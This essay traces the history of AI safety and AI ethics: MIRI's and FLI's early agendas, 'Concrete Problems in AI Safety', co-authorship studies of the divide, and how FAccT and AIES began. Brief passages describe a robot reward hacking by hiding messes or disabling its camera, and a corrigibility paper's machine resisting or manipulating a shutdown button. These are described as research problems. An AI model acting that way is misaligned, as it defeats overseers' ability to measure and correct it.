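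Some risk researchers have also come to want machines that make their own moral judgements, an idea Yampolskiy and Fox rejected. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, a prize-winning essay published by the research group AI Impacts, Sparks argues that a machine cannot be both general and good without making such judgements.

### Whose values?

The computer ethicists' questions returned partly because people had to supply the data. The workers who wrote and labelled the ETHICS examples were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, and they judged well-being from the point of view of a typical American. *JETHICS* (2025) applies the same categories to almost 78,000 Japanese examples. Its subject overlaps with the computer ethicists' old concern about bias, but it takes its concepts from elsewhere, citing moral philosophers such as Rawls for its definitions.

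*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of alignment research, notes that choosing an ethical theory for a machine also means deciding whose values to promote. It says that consequentialism has done well in machine learning, while practical uses of virtue ethics are still at an early stage. It also warns that careless choices could marginalise some schools of thought while a few cultures dominate AI development, a problem Friedman and Nissenbaum would have called preexisting bias.

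In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model, then trained a model on the result. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that evaluators should study how people use an AI system and how it affects society, as well as what the model can do. This would help evaluators find what Friedman and Nissenbaum called emergent bias, which appears only in use. Both projects resemble value-sensitive design, but this alone does not establish that they descended from it. Public consultation also covers only part of Friedman's method, since people who vote on a model's principles have no say in whether a hospital or bank should use the model.

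Other ideas from computer ethics are easy to trace in later work on AI. Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel adapted value-sensitive design to AI in 2021 and kept its name. In 2022 Nissenbaum and three colleagues applied her four barriers to accountability to machine learning. The "many hands" now include the people who collect the data and those who build on somebody else's model.

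## How did the separation shape the first AI safety agendas?

The first widely used lists of AI safety problems came from four documents published between 2014 and 2016: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, MIRI's technical research agenda, the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". These documents make very little use of computer ethics or machine ethics. One explanation is the separation between the communities. Another is that people trained in decision theory and machine learning picked problems they knew how to work on, and would have picked most of them even if the communities had been in closer contact.

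### Bostrom's book and MIRI's agenda

*Superintelligence* (2014) is about what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how people could build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and still get the result they want. He considered both capability control, which limits what the machine can do, for example by confining it, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Bostrom doubted that anyone could write human values down directly, and reviewed ways to specify them indirectly, such as having the machine work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. He also suggested that some philosophers might put off long-standing philosophical questions, since a well-designed superintelligence could answer them better.

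MIRI released its agenda on 23 December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In a revised version, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, discussed six topics:

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
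- **Decision theory:** what makes one available action better than another.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.
- **Error tolerance:** how to build an agent that lets people correct it.
- **Value specification:** how an agent can learn what its operators want.

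The decision theory problem arises when two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. A program that treats its opponent's choice as fixed will defect, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But identical programs must make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, and cooperating is better. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that gives the right answer both in this case and when the two programs are only similar.

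The agenda cites encouraging recent work on programs that can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperated reliably, and defectors could not exploit them. Peter Danielson had studied a very similar game in *Artificial Morality* in 1992, with players that could discover one another's principles before choosing. The agenda does not cite him. His book would not have solved the problem, since the newer programs used logical proofs about their opponents, but it was an obvious predecessor.

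Soares and Fallenstein thought a machine would have to learn values from examples. A machine trained on scenes of happy people might build cheerful animatronic figures, much like the tiny smiling faces in Yudkowsky's example. They therefore wanted the machine to identify distinctions that its examples didn't settle and ask its operators about them.

They recognised that total control of a superintelligence could give a few people unprecedented power. But they chose to "largely leave the philosophical questions aside", because somebody would need a method for learning values whichever moral view was correct. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it makes the choice of operators look less important than it is, because a machine that asks its operators about every unclear case will learn their answers.

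### The Puerto Rico conference

Ten days after MIRI released its agenda, the Future of Life Institute began a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, held from 2 to 5 January 2015. No journalists attended, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission, so the public record consists mainly of the programme and some slides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 people on the scientific organising committee. Nine came from AI research or AI companies, including all three founders of DeepMind. The other two were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Max Tegmark.

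The programme had sessions on the economy, on how and when people might create human-level AI, and on the intelligence explosion. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in the last of these, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. The final morning covered law and ethics. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a psychologist who studies moral judgement, Heather Roff, who worked on autonomous weapons, and the lawyer David Vladeck. One of their questions was who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

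The computer ethicist James Moor and the machine ethicist Wendell Wallach appear in the conference's group photograph, along with Bill Hibbard, whose paper the 2005 machine ethics symposium had rejected. The programme does not list Moor or Wallach as a speaker or panellist, though it leaves some panellists unnamed. The conference brought together people from all three communities, but the organisers gave most of the speaking time to AI researchers and economists.

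The organisers then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,000 people signed it. Musk promised $10 million for such research.

### The Future of Life Institute's priorities

The letter came with a list of research topics, which appeared in *AI Magazine* later in 2015. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) included far more of the older fields' subjects than MIRI had. Their short-term priorities begin with jobs and inequality. A section on law and ethics covers liability for autonomous vehicles, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics. They wrote that these questions would need lawyers, political scientists and ethicists as well as computer scientists.

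Under the heading of machine ethics, Russell and colleagues asked how a driverless car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against a nearly certain and expensive loss of property. Suppose that swerving would certainly cause $50,000 of damage but remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury. Swerving is then worth the cost only if preventing one injury is worth at least $50 million. Somebody has to choose that figure, and they asked whether national standards should set it.

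Russell and colleagues' technical priorities were verification, validity, security and control. Verifying a system means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the behaviour satisfies ψ". Such a proof can fail to help in two ways. An engineer might prove that a car stays in its lane (ψ) whenever the lane markings are visible (φ). When snow covers the markings, φ is false, so the proof guarantees nothing. And ψ is the wrong requirement if a child is standing in the lane. Russell and colleagues described validity as the question "Did I build the right system?" They thought that answering it involved ethics, and cited Wallach and Allen's point that a moral theory may take too much computation to guide a decision in time.

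The long-term priorities repeat these four technical headings but have no section on law and ethics. In them, Russell and colleagues wrote that specifying preferences "in the style of near-future machine ethics may not be practical" for powerful systems that act in many areas of life. Their example was a utility function that captures an entire body of law. Even a perfect literal version would work badly, because legislators expect people to interpret laws flexibly and share the values behind them. Russell and colleagues suggested that machines infer preferences from people's behaviour instead.

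The division into short-term and long-term research gave computer ethics and machine ethics a place in the agenda but kept them out of the part about superintelligence. This was partly sound, since MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical adviser, dealt with a single dilemma and nobody knew how to extend it to everything. But the division treated machine ethics as a method of writing rules, although Guarini had trained a neural network on moral cases and Allen and Wallach had recommended combining principles with learning. Liability and privacy also remain important as machines become more capable.

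### The 2015 grants

The priorities became the basis of a Future of Life Institute grant programme. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the programme, called it an important step for a very young field. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. A later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

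Wallach received $180,000 for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. In the proposal, he complained that people working on parts of the problem were "often unaware of efforts in complementary fields" and therefore repeated one another's work. The workshops were meant to bring those people together and led to the report *Control and Responsible Innovation*.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, received $200,000 for a project to build an AI that considers more than consequences when making moral judgements (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*). His team planned to identify morally relevant features, such as promises, rights and family roles, through moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning, and then weigh them using game theory and voting theory. The Andersons had done something similar with three duties from medical ethics, but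 Conitzer's team planned to include more features and more people's opinions. The project led to a conference paper on moral decision-making and an attempt to adapt a kidney exchange algorithm to human values (Bass Connections, *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*). By 2024 Conitzer also had a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024, *Now, Later, and Lasting*).

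Several other grants went to subjects that the older fields had studied:

- **Peter Asaro**, a philosopher who had written on robot ethics, studied who should be liable for harm by autonomous machines.
- **Francesca Rossi** worked on putting moral principles into systems in which people and machines decide together.
- **Daniel Weld** wanted planning programs to distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones.
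- **Heather Roff** examined what "meaningful human control" of weapons requires.
- **Michael Wooldridge**, with two Oxford colleagues from philosophy and applied ethics, began work on a code of ethics for AI researchers, a project the University of Oxford describes.

Machine ethicists therefore received some of the money, but not much. The grants to Wallach and Conitzer totaled $380,000, a little over 5 percent of the $7 million. Bostrom's planned Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy alone was to receive $1.5 million. Of the 37 lead investigators, only Wallach and Asaro seem to have had a long record in machine or robot ethics. The Andersons and Colin Allen are not on the list, but they may not have applied.

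### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for researchers in machine learning. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They thought that talk about superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and wanted problems that people could start experimenting on immediately. Their main example is a robot that cleans an office:

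| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, or switch off its own camera, so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a mobile phone because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

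They explained why such problems are hard to fix. To prevent side effects, for instance, a designer might subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

score = task reward − λ × *d*(current state, starting state)

Here *d* measures how much the office has changed, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This robot would avoid breaking the vase, but it would also lose points when a worker moves a chair, so it has a reason to put the chair back or stop the worker from moving it. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also be dangerous, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

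Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case in which the designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition therefore excludes harm that the designer intended. If a lender deliberately orders software that rejects black applicants, those rejections are not accidents under this definition.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under related problems and said that a thorough review was beyond its scope. But it strongly supported work on these subjects and predicted a "fruitful intersection" with research on accidents.

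Some of the accidents described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are also fairness problems. "Concrete Problems" notes that speech recognition systems do badly on accented speech and are usually overconfident about their mistakes. It treats this as distributional shift, since the speakers differ from those in the training data. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have called a similar failure emergent bias if the system had met users its designers did not expect. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different work. A machine learning researcher would try to make the program estimate its uncertainty, whereas someone trained in value-sensitive design would also ask why nobody had recorded those speakers.

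### Counting the references

The reference lists of the three shorter documents contain 311 entries. The table below counts works whose main subject is machine or robot ethics, or the moral problems of computing as computer ethicists studied them. It excludes legal and economic works, technical papers on privacy or fairness, and the risk community's writings on superintelligence.

| Document | References | Computer ethics | Machine or robot ethics |
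|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Future of Life Institute's priorities | 85 | 0 | 3 |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | 170 | 0 | 0 |

The three works are by Asaro, John Sullins, and Alan Winfield and colleagues. Counting two borderline items, Asaro's paper on robots in war and a British set of principles for robotics, would raise the number to five. Russell and colleagues discussed Wallach and Allen's work but left it out of the numbered list. None of the three lists includes work by Moor, Johnson, Floridi or the Andersons.

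The first safety agendas cited the AI risk community more than they cited computer ethics. Six of the 85 references in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" are reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites 11 works in a paragraph on what it calls the "futurist community". In MIRI's own agenda, 14 of the 56 references are to the institute's publications. Many of these are companion papers on the same topics, so the high number partly reflects how MIRI chose to publish its work.

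All three lists include a 1994 paper on machines and harm by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, which called on AI researchers to find formal versions of Asimov's First Law. Counting it as machine ethics would add one to each row. But Weld and Etzioni were AI researchers who wrote about planning programs, and their paper appeared years before machine ethicists began to meet. All three agendas cite this paper from their own field but little of the later machine ethics literature.

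Reference lists are an imperfect measure of influence, since people don't cite everything they have read. Others might also draw the boundaries of the fields differently, but only very different boundaries would make the older fields look influential.

### Was it training or separation?

The authors' training explains most of the topics they chose. A mathematician can make progress on logical uncertainty, and someone who trains neural networks can run an experiment on reward hacking. Neither would have learned to do this from a book on professional codes. The authors also left out subjects close to their own. Soares and Fallenstein omitted program verification because many people already worked on it, and Amodei and colleagues set aside computer security. Their omission of computer ethics is therefore weak evidence that they were ignorant of the field or hostile to it.

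Differences in training explain less of the separation where the two fields' subjects overlapped. Danielson wrote programs that played a formal game, and MIRI's researchers had the skills to use that work. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but did not cite Leveson and Turner's investigation of the Therac-25, one of the best-known accidents in computing. Reading about it might have led them to include companies and operators among the causes of accidents.

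The Future of Life Institute's list of research priorities is the best evidence that contact mattered. Russell and colleagues also had technical backgrounds, but they prepared the list with help from people at the conference. The lawyer Ryan Calo, Roff and Brynjolfsson all took part, and the list cites at least two works by each. However, the organisers invited them because they already wanted to discuss law, weapons and the economy, so the broader agenda may have led to the invitations rather than resulted from them.

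Attendance alone did not change much. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt are in the same photograph as Moor and Wallach, and Christiano had a grant from the institute. Eighteen months later, "Concrete Problems", which both men helped write, cited no work on machine ethics.

The effects of training are also hard to distinguish from those of the separation, because the separation affected what each group learned. If computer ethicists and AI researchers had shared graduate programmes since 1995, some of these authors might have studied both subjects. Most likely, training determined the agendas' central problems and the separation left gaps around them, especially about whose values a machine should learn and who must answer for its failures. With an ethicist among its authors, MIRI's agenda would probably still have included logical uncertainty, but it might have covered the operators in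 more detail.

### The agendas in 2026

MIRI has largely abandoned its 2014 agenda. Its researchers made progress on logical uncertainty in 2016, when they found a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improve them over time. But AI companies built powerful systems by training neural networks, without first developing the theory that Soares and Fallenstein wanted. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. It now works mainly on persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligence, an institutional problem that the agenda did not address.

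Bostrom's book now matters more as an argument than as a research programme, although developers routinely use both capability control, by confining and monitoring their models, and motivation selection, by training them to behave well. Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's priorities were too broad for any one group to carry out, but later researchers used them as a guide. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes many of its topics as ways to pursue those priorities. It also interprets the section on law and ethics as the technical problem of how an AI can serve several people or organisations with different interests. This makes the section easier for engineers to use, though a system that balances its users' interests perfectly could still harm people who have no say in it. The institute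 turned towards campaigning, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

"Concrete Problems" has had the most direct influence on technical work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) builds on it and on the MIRI and Future of Life Institute documents, and proposes training one model to predict what users want and another to satisfy those predictions. Researchers in 2026 still study reward hacking and scalable oversight under those names, but in language models instead of cleaning robots. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021.

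Researchers have also widened the paper's idea of safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real cases and looks for aspects that the original categories miss. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an ethics report, uses the five problems in its safety chapter but adds a 2022 list by Hendrycks and others that includes monitoring and the safety of the wider system around a model. A hospital that relied on the 2016 list would check whether its diagnostic program fails on unfamiliar patients, and with the later list it would also have to check whether anyone would notice those failures.

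## Does today's divide between AI ethics and AI safety come from this history?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety now publish at many of the same conferences but seldom write papers together. Several recent studies measure the divide between the two communities, but they all cover too recent a period to show how it began. The best evidence for that is the origins of the main conferences and the histories that researchers give of their own fields.

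### Who writes papers with whom?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that matched a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442.

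Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 counts as purely about safety, and one that scores 0 as purely about ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, fell in between. An author's score combines the scores of their papers.

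Roytburg and Miller then measured *homophily*, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same community, and found it was 83.1%. The network contained 1,233 authors with purely safety scores and 1,003 with purely ethics scores. If people in groups of those sizes chose co-authors at random, about 51% of the links (0.55² + 0.45²) would stay within a group.

The difference between 83% and 51% is large, but part of it comes from the method. A shared paper helps decide each co-author's label, so people who work together tend to get the same one. Under a strict reading of the definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not share a paper at all, so the links between communities must depend on a looser label, which Roytburg and Miller do not explain. They also found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had mixed scores, which means about half of this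 group had touched on both subjects, at least by keyword.

Their best-known claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller repeat it in the version published in July 2026. The underlying figures actually rank authors by how many co-authors they have. They give the share of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers that pass through the people at the top:

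| Authors | Real network | Same links, random labels | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With random labels, 86.4% of the chains still pass through the top 5% of authors. Prolific authors are on most routes through any network of this shape, so the concentration is very weak evidence about the divide.

Removing the 100 best-connected authors raises homophily to 85.8%, and removing the top 400 raises it to 90.7%. These authors evidently work across the two communities more often than others do.

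The separation is less dramatic when measured by the distance between people. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps. Ethics researchers are therefore no closer to one another, on average, than to safety researchers, and they look more like scattered small groups than a single camp.

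### What do the papers have in common?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered the safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

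Both sets of papers deal with opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and ways to learn human values, often from different angles. With an opaque model, for example, an ethics researcher may want a rejected loan applicant to know what to change, while a safety researcher may want to monitor what the model is computing. But methods that involve affected people in design are almost absent from the safety papers, and self-improving agents are mostly absent from the ethics papers.

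Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also described four ways of handling the divide. A language model scored 3,536 papers on how directly they engage with the other field and how far they combine its concerns with their own:

| Mode | Engages with the other field? | Combines both fields' concerns? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or not at all | Little or not at all | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Little or not at all | Yes | 72 |
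| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | Little or not at all | 32 |

Disengagement was not deliberate in all of the 95.4% of papers in the first row. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal, but a low score shows only that a paper did not discuss the subject. A paper on a technique for finding errors in a neural network counts as disengaged if it never discusses ethics. Most papers in any speciality would probably fail a similar test for a neighbouring one, and the study compares no other pair of fields.

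Few papers openly reject the other field's framing, but ethics papers do so more than four times as often as safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). Nearly a third of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning in machines, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. The papers that crossed between the communities before 2015 were also mostly about what a machine should value. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

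This gap matters in practice because one field's safeguard can cause a problem that the other field studies. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models' predictions against marginalised groups.

For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mostly recruited through a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was set up to bring the fields together. They asked about research on human participants, such as interviews and experiments, and grouped people by method rather than by whether they worked on ethics or safety. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least and valued research on human participants less than sociotechnical researchers did. Yet 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research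 area, and some interviewees thought the ethics and safety communities had similar goals. People who attend a joint conference are likely to be unusually open to the other field, so the wider fields may be further apart.

### Are there really two sides?

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the division into two camps is a stereotype. In this stereotype, the "Ethics" camp cares about present social harms and dismisses recent progress as hype, while the "Alignment" camp cares about extinction and treats it as a technical problem. In reality, the same person can fear both an AI that nobody can control and the company that owns it, and opinions vary on many questions, such as whether companies should publish their models' weights or whether concentrated corporate power is undemocratic.

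Bristow and colleagues do think the groups differ on one basic question, how likely AI systems are to escape human control. But they warn that sorting everyone into two camps drives out "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim carries weight because nobody expected it from them. This criticism is right about opinions, and it is compatible with the network study because people can hold a wide mix of views and still write papers mainly with their own colleagues.

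Harding and Kirk-Giannini would remove the boundary by definition. They recommend the simple view, which counts any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as AI safety. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A good definition should explain what unites the work people already call AI safety, and using it should help to reduce harm.
2. A definition limited to catastrophes leaves out bias and privacy, which also cause harm.
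3. A definition limited to the methods of safety engineering leaves out theoretical work on power-seeking machines and many proposals for governing AI.
4. The simple view includes all this work and explains what it has in common.
5. People should therefore judge each project on its merits, and researchers on social harms should take part in political discussions of AI safety.

The argument is convincing about who should take part when governments discuss AI safety. But it would not bring all of AI ethics under AI safety, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge, because some questions about power, legitimacy and justice are not about reducing harm. For example, many ethicists would object to a government program that rejected benefit claims without explanation or a right of appeal, even if every rejection was correct. Sharing a name would also not make researchers in the two fields read one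 another's papers.

An essay that OODA Loop reposted, apparently by the linguist Emily Bender, goes further and calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical. The record from 1995 to 2015 supports that criticism, since there was never a single community to split.

### The origins of FAccT

If the present divide simply continued the old one, AI ethics should have grown out of computer ethics or machine ethics. FAccT is a good test of this because it is one of the two main AI ethics conferences and its beginnings are well documented.

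It grew out of a one-day workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference, in Montreal on 12 December 2014. In their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas, presented the workshop as a response to a White House review of big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate against people even if nobody intended it. The conference's page for the workshop includes questions for researchers, such as how a program that classifies people can stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and how to test whether it complies with a policy.

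Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum analysed bias in computer systems in 1996, but at least one participant in the workshop seems not to have known of any field studying it. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe, that when she decided to study these questions in 2011, she knew of nobody else working on them. She was delighted to find people from law, computer science and policy at the workshop.

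The workshop became a conference in February 2018, at New York University's law school. According to ACM FAccT, it also built on workshops about recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, who ran a data privacy laboratory, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor. The two prizes went to a mathematical paper on how much accuracy a program loses when it has to be fair and a study of software that helps a Pennsylvania county assess reports of child maltreatment. The funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook. The press release does not mention ETHICOMP, CEPE or any other computer ethics body. The ACM, which had written codes of ethics since the 1970s, became FAccT's parent society only in 2019.

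Social scientists gained a larger role as the conference grew. In 2020 the organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and a session for criticism of the field itself, according to *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020). *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) traces the field to worries about machine learning in decisions with serious social consequences.

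Computer ethics reached FAccT through Nissenbaum's influence on Barocas, who had studied under her at New York University and written with her about big data and consent. But computer ethics societies had no visible part in founding the conference. The immediate causes were the spread of machine learning and political concern about it, which would probably have produced such a workshop even if computer ethicists and writers on superintelligence had been close colleagues for years.

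### The origins of AIES

AIES has different origins. In January 2015 the AAAI held a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, edited the papers. Machine ethicists and writers on superintelligence contributed to the same volume. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) came from the machine ethicists. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) reflected the Future of Humanity Institute's interests. Bill Hibbard, whose paper the 2005 symposium had turned down, contributed *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015).

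MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced that the workshop had also accepted a paper on corrigibility, the property of a machine that lets its makers correct it. The paper examines a machine with a shutdown button. If the machine places too little value on being shut down, it will resist, and if it places too much, it will try to make people press the button. None of the rules the paper considers avoids every such problem.

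A 2016 workshop at an AI conference in New York brought the communities closer still. The programme, the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, lists a talk at 1.30 by the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, followed by Walsh's "The Singularity May Never Be Near" and, at 2.50, a talk by MIRI's Nate Soares on how machines might learn values. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for people to attend, according to the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York*.

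Walsh edited the papers of another AAAI workshop, *AI, Ethics, and Society* (2017). The AAAI and the ACM used the same name for the new conference (AIES) in February 2018, which probably grew out of the workshops. AIES listed value alignment, data and bias, regulation, and job losses as its subjects. Wendell Wallach sat on the opening panel, and Patrick Lin, an editor of the *Robot Ethics* anthology, gave an invited talk (AIES 2018). Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk, was the philosophy chair. Kuipers and Mattei (2018), in *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society*, report that more than 300 people registered and that the conference sold out. The sponsors listed in AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, alongside Google, Facebook and the National Science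 Foundation.

One of the two main AI ethics conferences therefore began as a meeting place, partly funded by people worried about extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count all its papers as AI ethics, which blurs their comparison. For instance, their ethics papers probably include a 2020 AIES paper on role-playing the future of AI, which Burden et al. cite in their history of AI existential safety.

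### What AI safety inherited

AI safety grew much more directly out of the superintelligence-risk community. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute still exist, some donors and research problems carried over, and newcomers to the field still learn that it began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The history by Burden et al., for example, runs from Turing and Good through Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and then to the growth of neural networks, without mentioning machine ethics or computer ethics. Yet two of the papers it discusses have connections to ethics meetings. Bostrom's 2003 paper on superintelligence and paperclips appeared in the Baden-Baden proceedings, and the corrigibility paper was presented at the Austin workshop. Burden et al. discuss the ideas but leave out these meetings. Founding stories like this are evidence of how researchers see themselves now, and they can make the early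 communities look more separate than they were.

Machine ethics is now grouped with AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues name it as one of the field's roots, and Roytburg and Miller include "machine ethics" among their ethics keywords and "value misalignment" among their safety keywords. Two papers on how to make a machine act well could therefore be counted in opposite communities because they use different terms.

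AI safety is the older side of today's divide, and AI ethics is mostly new. The separation before 2015 helps to explain why AI safety has its own funders, forums and heroes. It is a weaker explanation of why the two fields did not merge afterwards, because FAccT's first workshop and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" both came out of machine learning, less than two years apart. The researchers involved could read one another's papers and attended the same conferences. They still built separate programmes, mainly because the AI ethics group started from discrimination in decisions about people and the AI safety group from accidents involving autonomous agents.

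Newer pressures could also keep the fields apart, regardless of their history. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that an adviser wanted only to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI, so the student planned to fit social questions into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research. Other interviewees' advisers had discouraged them from studying people at all. Such students may never meet researchers in the other field.

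### How could a citation study settle more?

Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics papers begin in 2018, so neither study can show whether a gap existed earlier, narrowed around 2015 and opened again. Shared authorship is also a poor measure of influence, because people often use ideas from people they have never written with.

A study of citations from 1995 to 2015 would be more useful. Researchers could sort works by where they appeared instead of by keyword, so that a work's category would not depend on its vocabulary. Computer ethics would include the ETHICOMP and CEPE proceedings and *Ethics and Information Technology*. Machine ethics would include the 2005 symposium and the main anthologies. The risk literature would include reports from SIAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and LessWrong posts, whose links would count as references.

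The researchers could then calculate a ratio for each pair of fields:

citation ratio = share of field A's references that go to field B ÷ field B's share of the works A could have cited

Dividing machine ethics' share of the risk writers' references by its share of the available works would show whether they cited it in proportion to its size. A ratio of 1 would mean they did. If machine ethics made up 10% of the works but received 2% of the references, the ratio would be 0.2. Engineering ethics and computer ethics would make a good comparison because they drifted apart without a quarrel. If their ratio was also about 0.2, the gap between machine ethics and risk research would need no special explanation. Researchers would also have to read the citations, since Yampolskiy and Fox cited machine ethicists largely to reject their approach.

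The same researchers could go on to trace the references in the first papers at FAccT, AIES and the safety workshops. If AI ethics inherited its distance from AI safety, its early papers should draw heavily on computer ethics or machine ethics and neglect risk research, as those fields did. If the distance is mostly new, the early papers should cite little from any of the three older communities, and the ratios between AI ethics and AI safety should fall only as each field develops its own literature.
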